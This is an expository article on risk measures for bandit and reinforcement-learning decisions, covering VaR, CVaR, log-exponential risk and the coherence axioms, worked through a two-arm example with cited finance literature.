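# Coherent risk measures, conditional value at risk and log-exponential risk in sequential decision-making

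## What is a risk measure, and when does it change a learner's choice?

A risk measure is a rule that turns a random loss into a single number, where a larger number means a worse prospect. Banks and insurers use risk measures to decide how much capital to hold against what they own or have promised to pay. Researchers who study learning by trial and error have adopted them because the field's usual aim, a high average reward, is sometimes wrong. Tan, Prashanth L.A. and Jagannathan (2022) give clinical trials and investment portfolios as examples in *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits*. They also describe a driver on the way to an important meeting, who may sensibly take a road that is slightly slower on average if its travel time hardly varies.

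### Rewards, losses and quantiles

Let X be a random reward, and let L = −X be the same outcome counted as a loss. A risk measure ρ assigns a number ρ(L) to the loss. Finance mostly works with losses and machine learning with rewards, so it helps to have a reward version too. The risk-adjusted value of X is −ρ(−X), which a risk-averse learner tries to make large. If ρ is the expectation, this value is the mean reward E[X]. If ρ(L) is the largest possible loss, it is the smallest possible reward.

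The example from here on has two options, or "arms". Arm S always pays 0.6. Arm R pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 0.9, which is 0.3 more than S pays. But someone who gets a single play and owes 0.5 by the evening may well have good reason to choose S, even knowing that R pays more on average. S is certain to cover her debt, while R has a 0.1 chance of leaving her with nothing.

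A learner can also rank arms by a quantile of the reward instead of the mean or the worst case. For a level τ between 0 and 1, the τ-quantile is the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) is at least τ. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) gives this definition and its name in finance, value at risk (VaR). Every quantile of S is 0.6. The quantile of R is 0 when τ is 0.1 or less, and 1 when τ is larger. A learner that ranks arms by VaR therefore picks S at τ = 0.05 and R at τ = 0.11.

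That sudden switch suggests a weakness in VaR, which ignores the size of any loss beyond the quantile. At τ = 0.11, arm R would still score 1 if its bad outcome were −100 instead of 0. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for the size of such losses by averaging over the worst cases, and log-exponential risk does so by giving bad outcomes exponentially more weight. Later sections score S and R under each measure and set out the axioms that define a coherent measure.

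Papers define VaR differently. Tan and colleagues define it for losses, at a confidence level α close to 1, so their 0.95-quantile of the loss corresponds to the 0.05-quantile of the reward with its sign flipped. The two versions can disagree where a distribution jumps. For example, at exactly τ = 0.1, the reward quantile of R is 0, while the negative of the 0.9-quantile of its loss is 1.

### Bandits, regret and optimism

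Unlike in the choices so far, the learner in a bandit problem does not know the odds. *Bandit Algorithms* (Lattimore and Szepesvari, 2017) describes a learner that faces K arms, each with an unknown reward distribution. In each of n rounds, it picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. If the learner knows in advance that S pays 0.6, then S and R form a one-armed bandit, the book's term for a problem with two arms, one of which has a fixed and known payoff.

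The usual yardstick is regret. Write μ* for the largest mean among the arms. The regret after n rounds is

Regret(n) = nμ* − E[X₁ + … + Xₙ],

the average shortfall against someone who knew the best arm and pulled it every time. It also equals a sum over arms, in which each arm contributes its gap (μ* minus its own mean) times the expected number of pulls it gets. With S and R that comes to 0.3 times the expected number of pulls of S. A reasonable minimum to ask is that regret be sublinear, meaning that regret divided by n goes to zero as n grows, so that the learner ends up choosing the best arm almost all the time.

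To get there the learner has to try arms that look poor, in case they only had bad luck. The principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty tells it how often: act as if each arm were as good as the data plausibly allow. Lattimore and Szepesvari compare this to eating the local food in a new country, on the ground that it could turn out to be wonderful, and revising the opinion after a few meals. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms put the principle into a formula. Each arm gets an index,

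average reward so far + √(2 log(1/δ) / number of pulls),

and the learner pulls the arm with the highest index. The second term is a bonus for being little explored, and δ is roughly the chance that the index falls below the arm's true mean.

Suppose n = 1,000 and δ = 1/n². The learner pulls each arm once, and R happens to return 0. A learner that simply followed the best average would now pull S for ever, since the average of S never moves from 0.6 and R never gets a second chance. Under UCB each arm starts with a bonus of about 5.26. S has the higher index and gets the next pull, after which its bonus drops to 3.72 and its index to 4.32. R still stands at 5.26, so the learner goes back to R. (The bonuses are large because the formula allows for noise as wide as a standard normal distribution. Half the bonus would be enough for rewards between 0 and 1, and the learner would still go back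 to R.)

For this choice of δ, Lattimore and Szepesvari prove that the regret is at most the sum of 3 × gap + 16 log(n)/gap over the inferior arms. For S and R, this bound is about 492 over 10,000 rounds and 738 over a million. A learner stuck on S would have a regret of 3,000 over 10,000 rounds and 300,000 over a million. When gaps may be arbitrarily small, a second bound applies that grows roughly as √(nK log n). No algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √(nK) across all problems of this type.

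The analysis so far counts every pull of S as an error that adds 0.3 to the regret. For the woman with the debt, a correctly working UCB learner would therefore favor the wrong arm, and would choose it more consistently with more data. Lattimore and Szepesvari acknowledge this problem with an example of two learners that determine a company's revenue. The first earns more on average but has a fair chance of earning less than the second, so a risk-sensitive owner may prefer the second. They also note that a risk measure cannot simply be applied to ordinary regret, because the expectation in regret's definition has already removed the randomness. The usual remedy is to change what "best arm" means. *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2014) describes this as replacing the mean with some function of the whole distribution.

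A choice often also changes the situation the learner faces next, and the standard model for this is a Markov decision process (MDP). The learner starts in some state, picks an action, receives a random reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In the episodic version that Wang and colleagues study, each episode lasts H steps, and then a new one begins. The learner follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and regret is the total over episodes of how far each policy fell short of the best one. A bandit is the special case with a single state and H = 1.

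### Why playing many times does not settle the matter

One natural objection to preferring S is that luck evens out, and it is a strong objection when rewards simply add up. R does worse than S with probability 0.1 over one play. This probability rises to 0.19 over two plays, because a single zero leaves R with at most 1 against 1.2 for S, but it falls to about 0.0016 over ten plays and below one in a trillion over a hundred.

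In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson attacked the general form of this reply. He had offered some colleagues at lunch a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would gladly take a hundred such bets. According to Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?*, the hundred bets together have a mean gain of $5,000 and about one chance in 2,300 of losing any money. Samuelson agreed that a loss was very unlikely, but objected that the largest possible loss had grown from $100 to $10,000, and that even a small probability of a ruinous loss must be given its full weight. Likewise, R can fall short of S by as much as 0.6n over n plays, and this maximum shortfall grows with n.

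According to Samuelson, an insurance company is protected by sharing risk among its owners. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers doubles the range of its possible losses. If it also doubles the number of owners, the most each owner can lose stays the same, and each loss becomes less likely. The colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. Similarly, if a hundred people each pull arm R once and split the proceeds, each gets close to 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If they keep their own results, about ten of them get nothing. Patients in a clinical trial cannot share their health outcomes in this way.

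A learner may also have to stop before its rewards average out. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) studies a bandit learner that starts with a budget and must stop permanently if the budget runs out. If we subtract 0.5 from the reward for each pull in the running example, S nets 0.1 and R nets either 0.5 or −0.5. A player who starts with 0.5 and always pulls R will go broke with probability 1/9, or 1/81 if she starts with 1. If she knew the odds, she would pull S first to build up her budget. After 45 pulls it would rise from 0.5 to 5, and the probability of going broke if she then switched to R would be about 1 in 3.5 billion.

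The learner in a bandit problem does not know which arm is safe. Riou and colleagues prove that when the budget stays small while the horizon grows, no policy can achieve sublinear regret in every such problem, if regret includes the reward forfeited by stopping early. The first few pulls, which an ordinary bandit learner can safely use to explore, may end the game with a probability that does not shrink as the horizon grows, and each early end forfeits reward proportional to the horizon. Riou and colleagues suggest that an ethics committee might set the budget before a trial.

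### Utility functions and rules for whole distributions

There are two different ways to build a preference for S into a decision rule. The older one gives each outcome x a utility u(x) and picks the option with the highest expected utility E[u(X)]. The rule is risk-averse if u flattens as x grows. If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, R has an expected utility of 0.9 whatever the shape of u between those points, so the rule picks S exactly when u(0.6) is above 0.9. The square root gives u(0.6) = 0.77, which is too low, while the fifth root gives 0.903, which is just high enough.

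Samuelson proved within this framework that an expected-utility maximiser must refuse a sequence of bets if she would refuse a single such bet at every level of wealth the sequence could bring her to. In a sequence of 100 bets, she would refuse the last one whatever the results of the first 99. The ninety-ninth then becomes the last bet, so she would refuse that too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Samuelson warned in a footnote that without the condition about wealth, a long sequence might be worth taking. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, worked out when that happens. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, summarises Ross's conditions as requiring that the harm from losing be limited and the benefit from winning be unlimited.

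Whelan looks at people who become less risk-averse as they get richer, the standard assumption in economics, and finds that adding more bets usually makes the offer harder to accept. With one common utility function, a person takes a single bet to win $200 or lose $100 if she has at least $401, but takes eleven such bets only if she has at least $1,103. That is just above the $1,100 she would lose in the worst case, so the threshold probably reflects the risk of losing everything more than her attitude to long runs of bets.

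The newer approach leaves the rewards alone and applies a rule to the whole distribution. A learner using VaR at τ = 0.05 prefers S without needing a utility curve. Stefánsson gives an example, similar to a famous one by the economist Maurice Allais, of choices that such rules can allow but expected utility cannot. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets. Option A pays $3,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and option B pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34; otherwise both pay nothing. A cautious person who knows that the ticket is one of the first 34 may take B for the sure $2,400. If she doesn't know this, she may take A, since she will probably get nothing either way and A has the higher mean ($1,155 against $816). No utility function permits both choices, because tickets 35 to 100 add the same amount to the expected utility of each option. The two approaches can overlap, since log-exponential risk ranks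 options exactly as an exponential utility function would, but CVaR in general matches no utility function.

Samuelson's colleague, who refuses one bet but takes a hundred, is inconsistent only if he accepts a principle that Stefánsson calls Event-Wise Dominance: if you prefer one option given each of several events that between them cover every case, you should prefer it before you know which event holds. The cautious ticket-holder already breaks that principle, so someone who finds her choices reasonable has no ground for calling the colleague irrational. That seems right, but Stefánsson notes a drawback, crediting the point to the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Without the principle, the judgement of a bet can depend on whether one considers it alone or as part of a bundle. For example, S has the higher 0.05-quantile on each separate pull, 0.6 against 0, but R has the higher 0.05-quantile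 on the total of a hundred pulls, 85 against 60. Whoever gives a learner a risk measure therefore also has to decide whether it applies to each reward or to the total.

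## What makes a risk measure coherent?

So far, any rule that turns a random loss into a number has counted as a risk measure, even a bad one. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all four. They were writing about finance, so it helps to read ρ(L) as an amount of money. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, define ρ(L) as the smallest sum that must be added to a position to make it acceptable to a supervisor. A position with ρ(L) ≤ 0 is already acceptable.

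### The four axioms

Monotonicity requires that

ρ(L) ≤ ρ(L′) whenever L ≤ L′ in every outcome.

If one position never loses more than another, it should not need more capital. A popular rule, the mean loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation, violates this requirement. Consider a free lottery ticket that pays 1 with probability 0.1. Its mean loss is −0.1 and its standard deviation is 0.3, so with a multiple of 1 its risk is 0.2, while having no ticket has a risk of 0. Under this rule, someone who accepts the free ticket needs more capital, even though the ticket cannot lose money, because the standard deviation treats unusually good outcomes just like unusually bad ones.

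Translation invariance requires that

ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c for every constant c.

Under a coherent risk measure, adding a sure loss of 10 raises the risk by 10, and adding 10 in cash lowers it by 10. Without this property, ρ(L) would not work as a capital requirement, because adding ρ(L) in cash might not bring the risk to zero. The property fails for E[max(L, 0)], the average loss when every gain counts as zero, which Föllmer and Weber trace to an actuarial work of 1868. For a fair coin toss that wins or loses 1, this measure equals 0.5. If the player sets aside 0.5 in cash, the outcomes become a loss of 0.5 and a gain of 1.5, and the measure falls only to 0.25.

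Subadditivity requires that

ρ(L + L′) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(L′).

Gains on one position can offset losses on another, so holding both should not take more capital than holding each separately. VaR violates this axiom, called subadditivity. Suppose a bank makes two independent, interest-free loans of 100, each with a 4% chance of defaulting and returning nothing. Each loan has a 96% chance of causing no loss, so its 95% VaR, the 0.95-quantile of the loss, is 0. The chance that at least one loan defaults is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is more than 5%, so the 95% VaR of the pair is 100, although the VaRs of the separate loans add up to 0.

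For the same reason, VaR can discourage diversification. A bank with 100 to lend has a VaR of 0 if it lends everything to one borrower and 50 if it lends half to each of two borrowers. But Föllmer and Weber note that VaR is convex, and so never penalises diversification, when losses are jointly normal and the confidence level is at least 50%.

Positive homogeneity requires that

ρ(λL) = λρ(L) for every λ ≥ 0.

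A coherent risk measure is positively homogeneous, so doubling the stakes doubles the risk. One practical benefit, which Rockafellar (2007) shows in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, is that rescaling the units of cost does not change an optimisation problem built from such measures. Log-exponential risk, which for losses is (1/β) log E[exp(βL)], breaks this axiom. With β = 1, a fair coin toss that wins or loses 1 has a risk of 0.43, while one that wins or loses 2 has a risk of 1.33, about three times as much.

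A risk measure can pass all four tests and still be a poor choice. Rockafellar points out that a measure based on a single possible future, ignoring all others, is coherent. The mean is also coherent, although it involves no aversion to risk. He treats aversion as a separate condition, which requires ρ(L) to exceed E[L] whenever L is not constant.

### Convexity, and two senses of "coherent"

Subadditivity and positive homogeneity together imply another property, convexity. For any weight w between 0 and 1,

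ρ(wL + (1 − w)L′) ≤ ρ(wL) + ρ((1 − w)L′) = wρ(L) + (1 − w)ρ(L′).

The inequality is subadditivity and the equality is positive homogeneity. Föllmer and Schied, in *Convex and coherent risk measures*, explain convexity with an investor who spends a fraction w of her resources on one strategy and the rest on another. Diversifying in this way should not increase her risk.

*The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022) notes that if holding nothing has zero risk, any two of convexity, subadditivity and positive homogeneity imply the third. Suppose ρ is convex and subadditive. Subadditivity gives ρ(2L) ≤ 2ρ(L). Convexity, applied to an equal mixture of 2L and nothing, gives ρ(L) ≤ ½ρ(2L). So ρ(2L) must equal 2ρ(L), and similar steps work for other multiples. A convex measure that isn't positively homogeneous therefore can't be subadditive either. Log-exponential risk is convex,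 and the coin toss shows that it lacks both other properties, because one ticket has a risk of 0.43 and two tickets on the same toss have a risk of 1.33, which is more than twice as much.

Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, proposed convex risk measures, which keep monotonicity and translation invariance but replace the other two axioms with convexity. Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin, and separately Heath, had the same idea at about the same time.

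For a translation-invariant risk measure, convexity follows from an assumption that looks weaker, that a mixture is never riskier than the riskier of its two components. If each position is given its own capital, the resulting positions L − ρ(L) and L′ − ρ(L′) both have zero risk, so any mixture of them has a risk of at most zero. Taking the constants back out by translation invariance gives the convexity inequality.

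Rockafellar arranged the axioms differently, and his arrangement is one source of confusion about the word "coherent". His conditions, written for a loss L, are:

- R1: ρ(C) = C for every constant C.
- R2: ρ is convex.
- R3: ρ is monotone.
- R4: if acceptable losses come arbitrarily close to L, in mean squared difference, then L is acceptable too.
- R5: ρ(λL) = λρ(L) for every λ > 0.

A measure that meets R1 to R4 is coherent "in the extended sense", and one that also meets R5 is coherent "in the basic sense". Translation invariance is not listed because it follows from R1 and R2. For 0 < w < 1, L + c is a mixture of L/(1 − w), with weight 1 − w, and the constant c/w, with weight w. Convexity gives ρ(L + c) ≤ (1 − w)ρ(L/(1 − w)) + c. If ρ is always finite, the right-hand side approaches ρ(L) + c as w shrinks to zero. Applying the same argument to L + c and −c gives the reverse inequality.

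R4 is a technical condition that holds if there are finitely many outcomes and ρ is finite. In that setting, the basic sense matches the four original axioms, while the extended sense covers every convex risk measure that assigns zero risk to holding nothing. Log-exponential risk is therefore coherent in Rockafellar's extended sense but not in the original sense. From here on, unqualified "coherent" means satisfying the original four axioms.

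| Measure of the loss | Monotone | Translation invariant | Subadditive | Positively homogeneous | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| VaR | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Average loss with gains counted as zero | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
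| Log-exponential risk | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

### The worst case over a set of distributions

Every coherent measure has a second description, which mathematicians call its dual representation. When there are finitely many outcomes, ρ is coherent exactly when some set 𝒬 of probability distributions satisfies

ρ(L) = max of E_Q[L] over all Q in 𝒬,

where E_Q[L] is the expected loss if the outcomes have the probabilities in Q. The statistician Peter Huber proved this in 1981, in a different context, long before the word "coherent" came into use for risk.

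One direction, that the largest expected loss over 𝒬 is coherent, is easy to check. A single expectation satisfies all four axioms, and taking the maximum of several preserves them. For subadditivity, if Q is the distribution in 𝒬 that gives L + L′ its largest expected value, that value is E_Q[L] + E_Q[L′], and neither term can exceed its own maximum over 𝒬.

For the other direction, start from a coherent ρ and let 𝒬 contain every distribution under which no acceptable position has a positive expected loss. Since L − ρ(L) is always acceptable, E_Q[L] ≤ ρ(L) for each Q in 𝒬. We still need to show that some Q in 𝒬 reaches ρ(L). Suppose none does, and pick a number m between the largest E_Q[L] and ρ(L). Then L − m is not acceptable. The acceptable positions form a convex cone, meaning that their mixtures and positive multiples are also acceptable, so a plane through the origin separates L −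 m from all of them. The plane assigns a weight to each outcome. By monotonicity, no weight is negative, so the weights can be rescaled to add up to 1 and form a distribution. This distribution belongs to 𝒬 and gives L − m a positive expected loss, so its expected loss for L is above m, which contradicts the choice of m.

For example, let q be the probability that arm R fails and pays 0. Suppose the learner believes q is 0.1, and 𝒬 contains every q from 0.05 to 0.3. The worst case for R is q = 0.3, so ρ is −0.7 and the risk-adjusted value is 0.7, which is higher than the sure 0.6 from arm S. If 𝒬 extended to 0.5, the risk-adjusted value of R would be 0.5, and S would be the better choice.

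Suppose we also hold an insurance ticket that pays 1 only if R fails. Its worst case is q = 0.05, so its value is 0.05. The separate values of the arm and the ticket add up to 0.75, but together they always pay 1, so they are worth 1. The sum is too pessimistic because it uses a high probability of R failing to value the arm and a low one to value the ticket.

A convex measure has a similar description, in which each distribution carries a penalty α(Q):

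ρ(L) = max of E_Q[L] − α(Q) over all Q.

The smallest penalty that works is the largest expected loss, under Q, of any acceptable position. For a coherent measure this penalty can only be zero or infinite, since if one acceptable position has a positive expected loss under Q, its multiples are also acceptable and have expected losses as large as one likes. A distribution is then either in the set or out of it. (With infinitely many outcomes, both formulas need a continuity condition such as R4, and the maximum may become a supremum.)

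With a finite penalty, pessimistic distributions count for more as the stake grows, because expected losses grow while the penalty on each distribution stays the same. Suppose the penalty α(q) = 2(q − 0.1)², which is zero at the learner's own estimate, replaces the set in the example. At a stake of 1, the worst penalised case for R is q = 0.35, which gives R a value of 0.65 + 0.125 = 0.775, compared with 0.6 for S. At a stake of 3, the worst case moves to q = 0.85, and R is worth 1.575, compared with 1.8 for S. The preference switches at a stake of 2.4. Under the coherent measure with q between 0.05 and 0.3, R is better at every stake because both values grow in proportion to the stake.

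### Caution about a wrong model

The dual representation suggests that a decision-maker may be risk-averse because she doubts her probabilities, whether or not she dislikes variance. Rockafellar describes the set 𝒬 as a way to test the dangers of trusting the nominal distribution too much. Föllmer and Weber treat its members as plausible models, with the penalty determining how seriously each is taken. The mean corresponds to complete trust in a single distribution, and the worst case to no trust in any. For CVaR, 𝒬 contains the distributions that give no outcome more than a fixed multiple of its nominal probability.

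Rockafellar also describes an intermediate case that would suit someone who knows the odds only roughly. Suppose an engineer knows that 2% of years bring a flood, but not how severe floods are likely to be. She can let 𝒬 contain every distribution that gives flood years a total probability of 2%. Her measure is then 0.98 times the worst loss in an ordinary year plus 0.02 times the worst loss in a flood year.

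The measures that fail the axioms have no such interpretation. VaR is not convex, so no set of distributions produces it. Mean plus standard deviation has a similar formula, but some of the weights can be negative. For the free lottery ticket, the weights are −0.2 on winning and 1.2 on not winning, so the prize counts as a loss.

Economists arrived at the same formulas by studying preferences. Föllmer and Weber cite Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) for the coherent case and Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) for the convex one. In these theories, a curved utility function expresses aversion to known risks, and the convexity of ρ expresses aversion to a wrong model. But someone who fully trusts her probabilities and hates bad outcomes may use the same ρ as someone who is indifferent to risk but distrusts her probabilities, so we can't infer the motive from ρ alone. The two should differ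 as data accumulate, because doubts about the model ought to shrink while a dislike of bad outcomes need not. A learner that keeps the same risk measure throughout never narrows 𝒬 to reflect what it has learned.

### Does twice the position mean twice the risk?

Positive homogeneity is the most disputed of the four axioms. Scandolo and Acerbi's *Liquidity and coherent risk measures* summarises the complaint that, in many cases, doubling a portfolio should more than double its risk. Föllmer and Schied give liquidity as an example. An investor can usually sell a few shares at the quoted price, but one who has to sell a large holding at short notice pushes the price down.

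Föllmer and Weber object more broadly that, under a coherent measure, an acceptable position stays acceptable however large it becomes. Suppose someone borrows 0.6 to play arm R, so that she gains 0.4 or loses 0.6. With q between 0.05 and 0.3, the risk of this position is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, which is acceptable. A position a million times as large has a risk of −100,000, so it counts as even safer, although it has a 10% chance of losing 600,000. Under the penalised version, the position is acceptable only up to a stake of 2.4. *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* (2022) concludes more generally that a regulator who limits investment portfolios with a positively homogeneous measure cannot rule out in advance that investors will exploit it in this way, unless the measure is as strict as the worst case.

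Limits on hedging can also make a risk measure lose homogeneity. Suppose a supervisor lets a bank offset its risk with other trades but limits their size. The permitted trades may fully cover a small position but only partly cover one ten times as large, which then needs more than ten times the capital. Föllmer and Weber note that a coherent measure generally becomes convex but not coherent under such limits, and that this was one of the original reasons for introducing convex measures.

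In *Liquidity risk theory and coherent measures of risk*, Acerbi and Scandolo (2008) reply that the liquidity objection confuses a portfolio with its value. The axioms apply to amounts of money, and in an illiquid market, selling twice as many shares may not bring in twice as much money. Suppose the quoted price is 10 and selling n thousand shares lowers the average price received by 0.1n. Selling 10,000 shares brings in 90,000, which is 10,000 below the quoted value. Selling 20,000 brings in 160,000, a shortfall of 40,000. Doubling the number of shares quadruples the loss, so a positively homogeneous measure gives four times the risk. Acerbi and Scandolo find that coherent measures are convex as functions of the portfolio, so there is no need to assume convexity as a new axiom.

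This seems a good answer to the liquidity problem, but it does not help with the million-fold bet on R, where the money does scale with the stake. One could add the cost of bankruptcy to the loss, but that requires deciding how much worse a large loss is than a small one, which is what a utility function specifies.

### Is combining positions always safer?

Subadditivity has critics too, and some of them defend VaR. Suppose the bank with 100 to lend has 10 in capital, so that any default ruins it. It fails with probability 4% if it makes one loan and 7.84% if it splits the money between two. Someone who cares only about whether the bank survives should therefore prefer the single loan, which also has the lower VaR. The bank's creditors have reason to prefer two loans, because a single default then costs them 40 instead of 90, and their expected loss falls from 3.6 to about 3.2.

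Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Coherent Risk Measure be Too Subadditive?*, find that subadditivity can be a problem even for people who care about the size of the loss. If two insurers merge and keep all their capital, the uncovered loss cannot rise, since one insurer's surplus can pay for the other's deficit. But a subadditive rule may let the merged firm hold less capital, and this may increase the uncovered loss by more than pooling reduces it.

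In their example, each insurer's loss is uniform between 0 and 1. The two losses are independent below 0.9 but identical above it, so the insurers always have their worst years together. Each must hold capital equal to its CVaR at the 85% level, the average of its worst 15% of losses. Separately, they need 0.925 each, or 1.85 in total, while the merged firm needs only 1.8. The merger raises the average uncovered loss from about 0.0056 for the two insurers combined to 0.01, because it lowers the capital requirement to reflect diversification that is absent in the years when the capital is needed.

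Dhaene and colleagues also prove that if a merger must not increase the uncovered loss in any outcome, a subadditive rule has to be exactly additive for every pair of firms that could both exceed their capital at once. As a compromise, they propose requiring only that a merger not increase the sum of the average uncovered loss and the cost of holding capital. Any subadditive rule that requires at least as much capital as VaR at level 1 − ε meets this condition, where ε is the cost per unit of capital. In the example, with ε = 0.15, the merger meets it because it saves 0.0075 in capital costs and adds about 0.0044 to the average uncovered loss.

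The paper *Expected Shortfall* is much stricter, stating that "no sensible set of axioms could in any case admit sub-additivity violations". Dhaene and colleagues answer that no set of axioms is best for every purpose, and that the label "coherent" misleads if it suggests that all other measures are inadequate. Their argument is the stronger one for regulation, since creditors, owners and supervisors want different things from a merger. Much of their objection does not apply to a single learner adding up its own rewards, because it has no separate firms whose limited liability could contain a loss, and nobody lowers its capital as a reward for diversifying.

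Convexity has a statistical drawback that matters for learning. Föllmer and Weber explain that VaR is robust in the classical sense, because a small change to the distribution usually changes it only a little, whereas convex measures that depend only on the distribution are not. For example, raising the probability of a loss of a million from zero to 0.001 raises the mean loss by about 1,000 but may hardly change the 95% VaR. Kou and Peng (2014) therefore proposed going back to VaR. Föllmer and Weber point out that convex measures are meant to respond to extreme losses, and that CVaR has the highest score possible for such measures on a newer scale of degrees of robustness. Even so, estimates of these measures from samples depend on outcomes that may have occurred only a few times, or not at all.

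## How does conditional value at risk work?

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level τ is the average reward over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. At τ = 1 it equals the mean, and as τ shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst possible reward. CVaR is also called expected shortfall or average value at risk in finance, where the sign is usually flipped so that a larger number means a larger loss.

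### Splitting a lump of probability

If a reward has a continuous distribution, exactly a fraction τ of its outcomes lie at or below the τ-quantile q, and CVaR is simply the average of those outcomes, E[X | X ≤ q]. This doesn't work for arm R. At τ = 0.2 its quantile is 1, and since R never pays more than 1, the average of all outcomes up to the quantile is just the mean, 0.9. To get the worst fifth of outcomes, we have to split the lump of probability at 1. Failures fill the first 0.1 of the fifth and successes fill the other 0.1, so

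CVaR of R at τ = 0.2 is (0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 1) / 0.2 = 0.5.

Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give a definition that does the splitting for any distribution:

CVaR_τ(X) = (E[X; X ≤ q] + q(τ − P(X ≤ q))) / τ,

where E[X; X ≤ q] is the expected reward if outcomes above q count as zero. The second term takes out the part of the lump that doesn't fit. For R it gives (0.9 + 1 × (0.2 − 1)) / 0.2, which is again 0.5. They also prove that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below level τ.

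Arm S always pays 0.6, so its CVaR is 0.6 at every level. A learner that ranks arms by CVaR therefore picks S at τ = 0.2, where R has a CVaR of 0.5, and R at τ = 1, where R has a CVaR of 0.9. For τ above 0.1 the CVaR of R is 1 − 0.1/τ, so the two arms tie at τ = 0.25.

| τ | CVaR of S | CVaR of R | VaR of R | Average of R up to its quantile, unsplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
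| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

VaR and the unsplit average both jump just above τ = 0.1, while CVaR rises smoothly. Unlike VaR, CVaR also depends on the size of the bad outcome. If R yielded −100 when it failed, its CVaR at τ = 0.11 would fall from 0.09 to about −91.

Doubling every reward doubles every quantile, and so doubles CVaR. At τ = 0.2, the CVaR of S becomes 1.2 and that of R becomes 1.0. The two still tie at τ = 0.25, as they would if all rewards were multiplied by any other positive number.

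Without the split, the measure isn't coherent. In the earlier example, a bank makes two independent loans of 100, each with a 4% chance of default. At the 5% level, the unsplit average loss is 4 for each loan but 102 for the pair, far above the sum of 8, which violates subadditivity. The CVaR of the loss is 80 for each loan and about 103 for the pair, well below the sum of 160. Acerbi and Tasche use a similar example with two bonds that never default together. The name can cause confusion because Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, uses "CVaR" for the unsplit average and so calls it incoherent in general.

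### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Sorting outcomes and splitting lumps is awkward when the distribution depends on a decision that someone has yet to make. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that avoids both steps. For rewards, it is

CVaR_τ(X) = max over b of b − E[(b − X)⁺]/τ,

where (b − X)⁺ is the amount by which X falls short of b, or zero if it doesn't. We can think of b as a target. A higher target earns more credit, but each unit of expected shortfall costs 1/τ.

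To find the best b, suppose we raise it by a tiny amount ε. The first term grows by ε. The shortfall grows by ε in every outcome at or below b, so the cost grows by ε × P(X ≤ b)/τ. Raising b therefore pays as long as P(X ≤ b) is less than τ. By the same reasoning, lowering b pays as long as P(X < b) is more than τ. The best b must satisfy

P(X < b) ≤ τ ≤ P(X ≤ b),

which makes it a τ-quantile. If we put b = q into the formula, the expected shortfall is q × P(X ≤ q) − E[X; X ≤ q], and the result is exactly the tail average with the lump already split.

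For R at τ = 0.2, the expression equals b/2 for b between 0 and 1, peaks at 0.5 when b = 1, and then falls steeply. At τ = 0.1, it is zero for every b from 0 to 1. At this level, the two definitions of VaR give different values for R, 0 and 1, but CVaR is 0 whichever we use as b. Rockafellar explains that the best value in an optimisation problem generally behaves much better than the choice that achieves it. He adds that quantile regression, an older statistical method, uses an equivalent minimisation, but that researchers in that field wanted the best b and paid little attention to the best value.

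The formula also makes CVaR practical to optimise, because one can search for the decision and for b at the same time. Suppose an investor considers n equally likely scenarios, and her reward xᵢ in scenario i is a linear function of the amounts she invests. She can add a variable zᵢ for the shortfall in each scenario and maximise

b − (z₁ + … + zₙ)/(τn), subject to zᵢ ≥ b − xᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0.

This is a linear program, which standard software can solve even at large sizes. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* presents this shortcut as one of the main advantages of CVaR over VaR.

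### The worst case behind CVaR, and why it is coherent

Like every coherent measure, CVaR is a worst case over a set of distributions. With finitely many outcomes,

CVaR_τ(X) = min of E_Q[X] over all Q that give no outcome more than 1/τ times its nominal probability.

To see why, suppose an adversary chooses Q to minimize the expected reward and can multiply each nominal probability by at most 1/τ. He assigns as much probability as he can to the worst outcome, then to the next worst, and so on until the total reaches 1. The outcomes he has used then have a total nominal probability of τ, perhaps counting only part of the last one. The expected reward under Q is therefore the average over the worst fraction τ of the nominal distribution. For R at τ = 0.2, he can multiply probabilities by up to five, so he raises the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.5, and the expected reward falls to 0.5.

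The adversary's problem and the choice of b fit together. For any b and any permitted Q,

b − E[(b − X)⁺]/τ ≤ b − E_Q[(b − X)⁺] ≤ E_Q[X].

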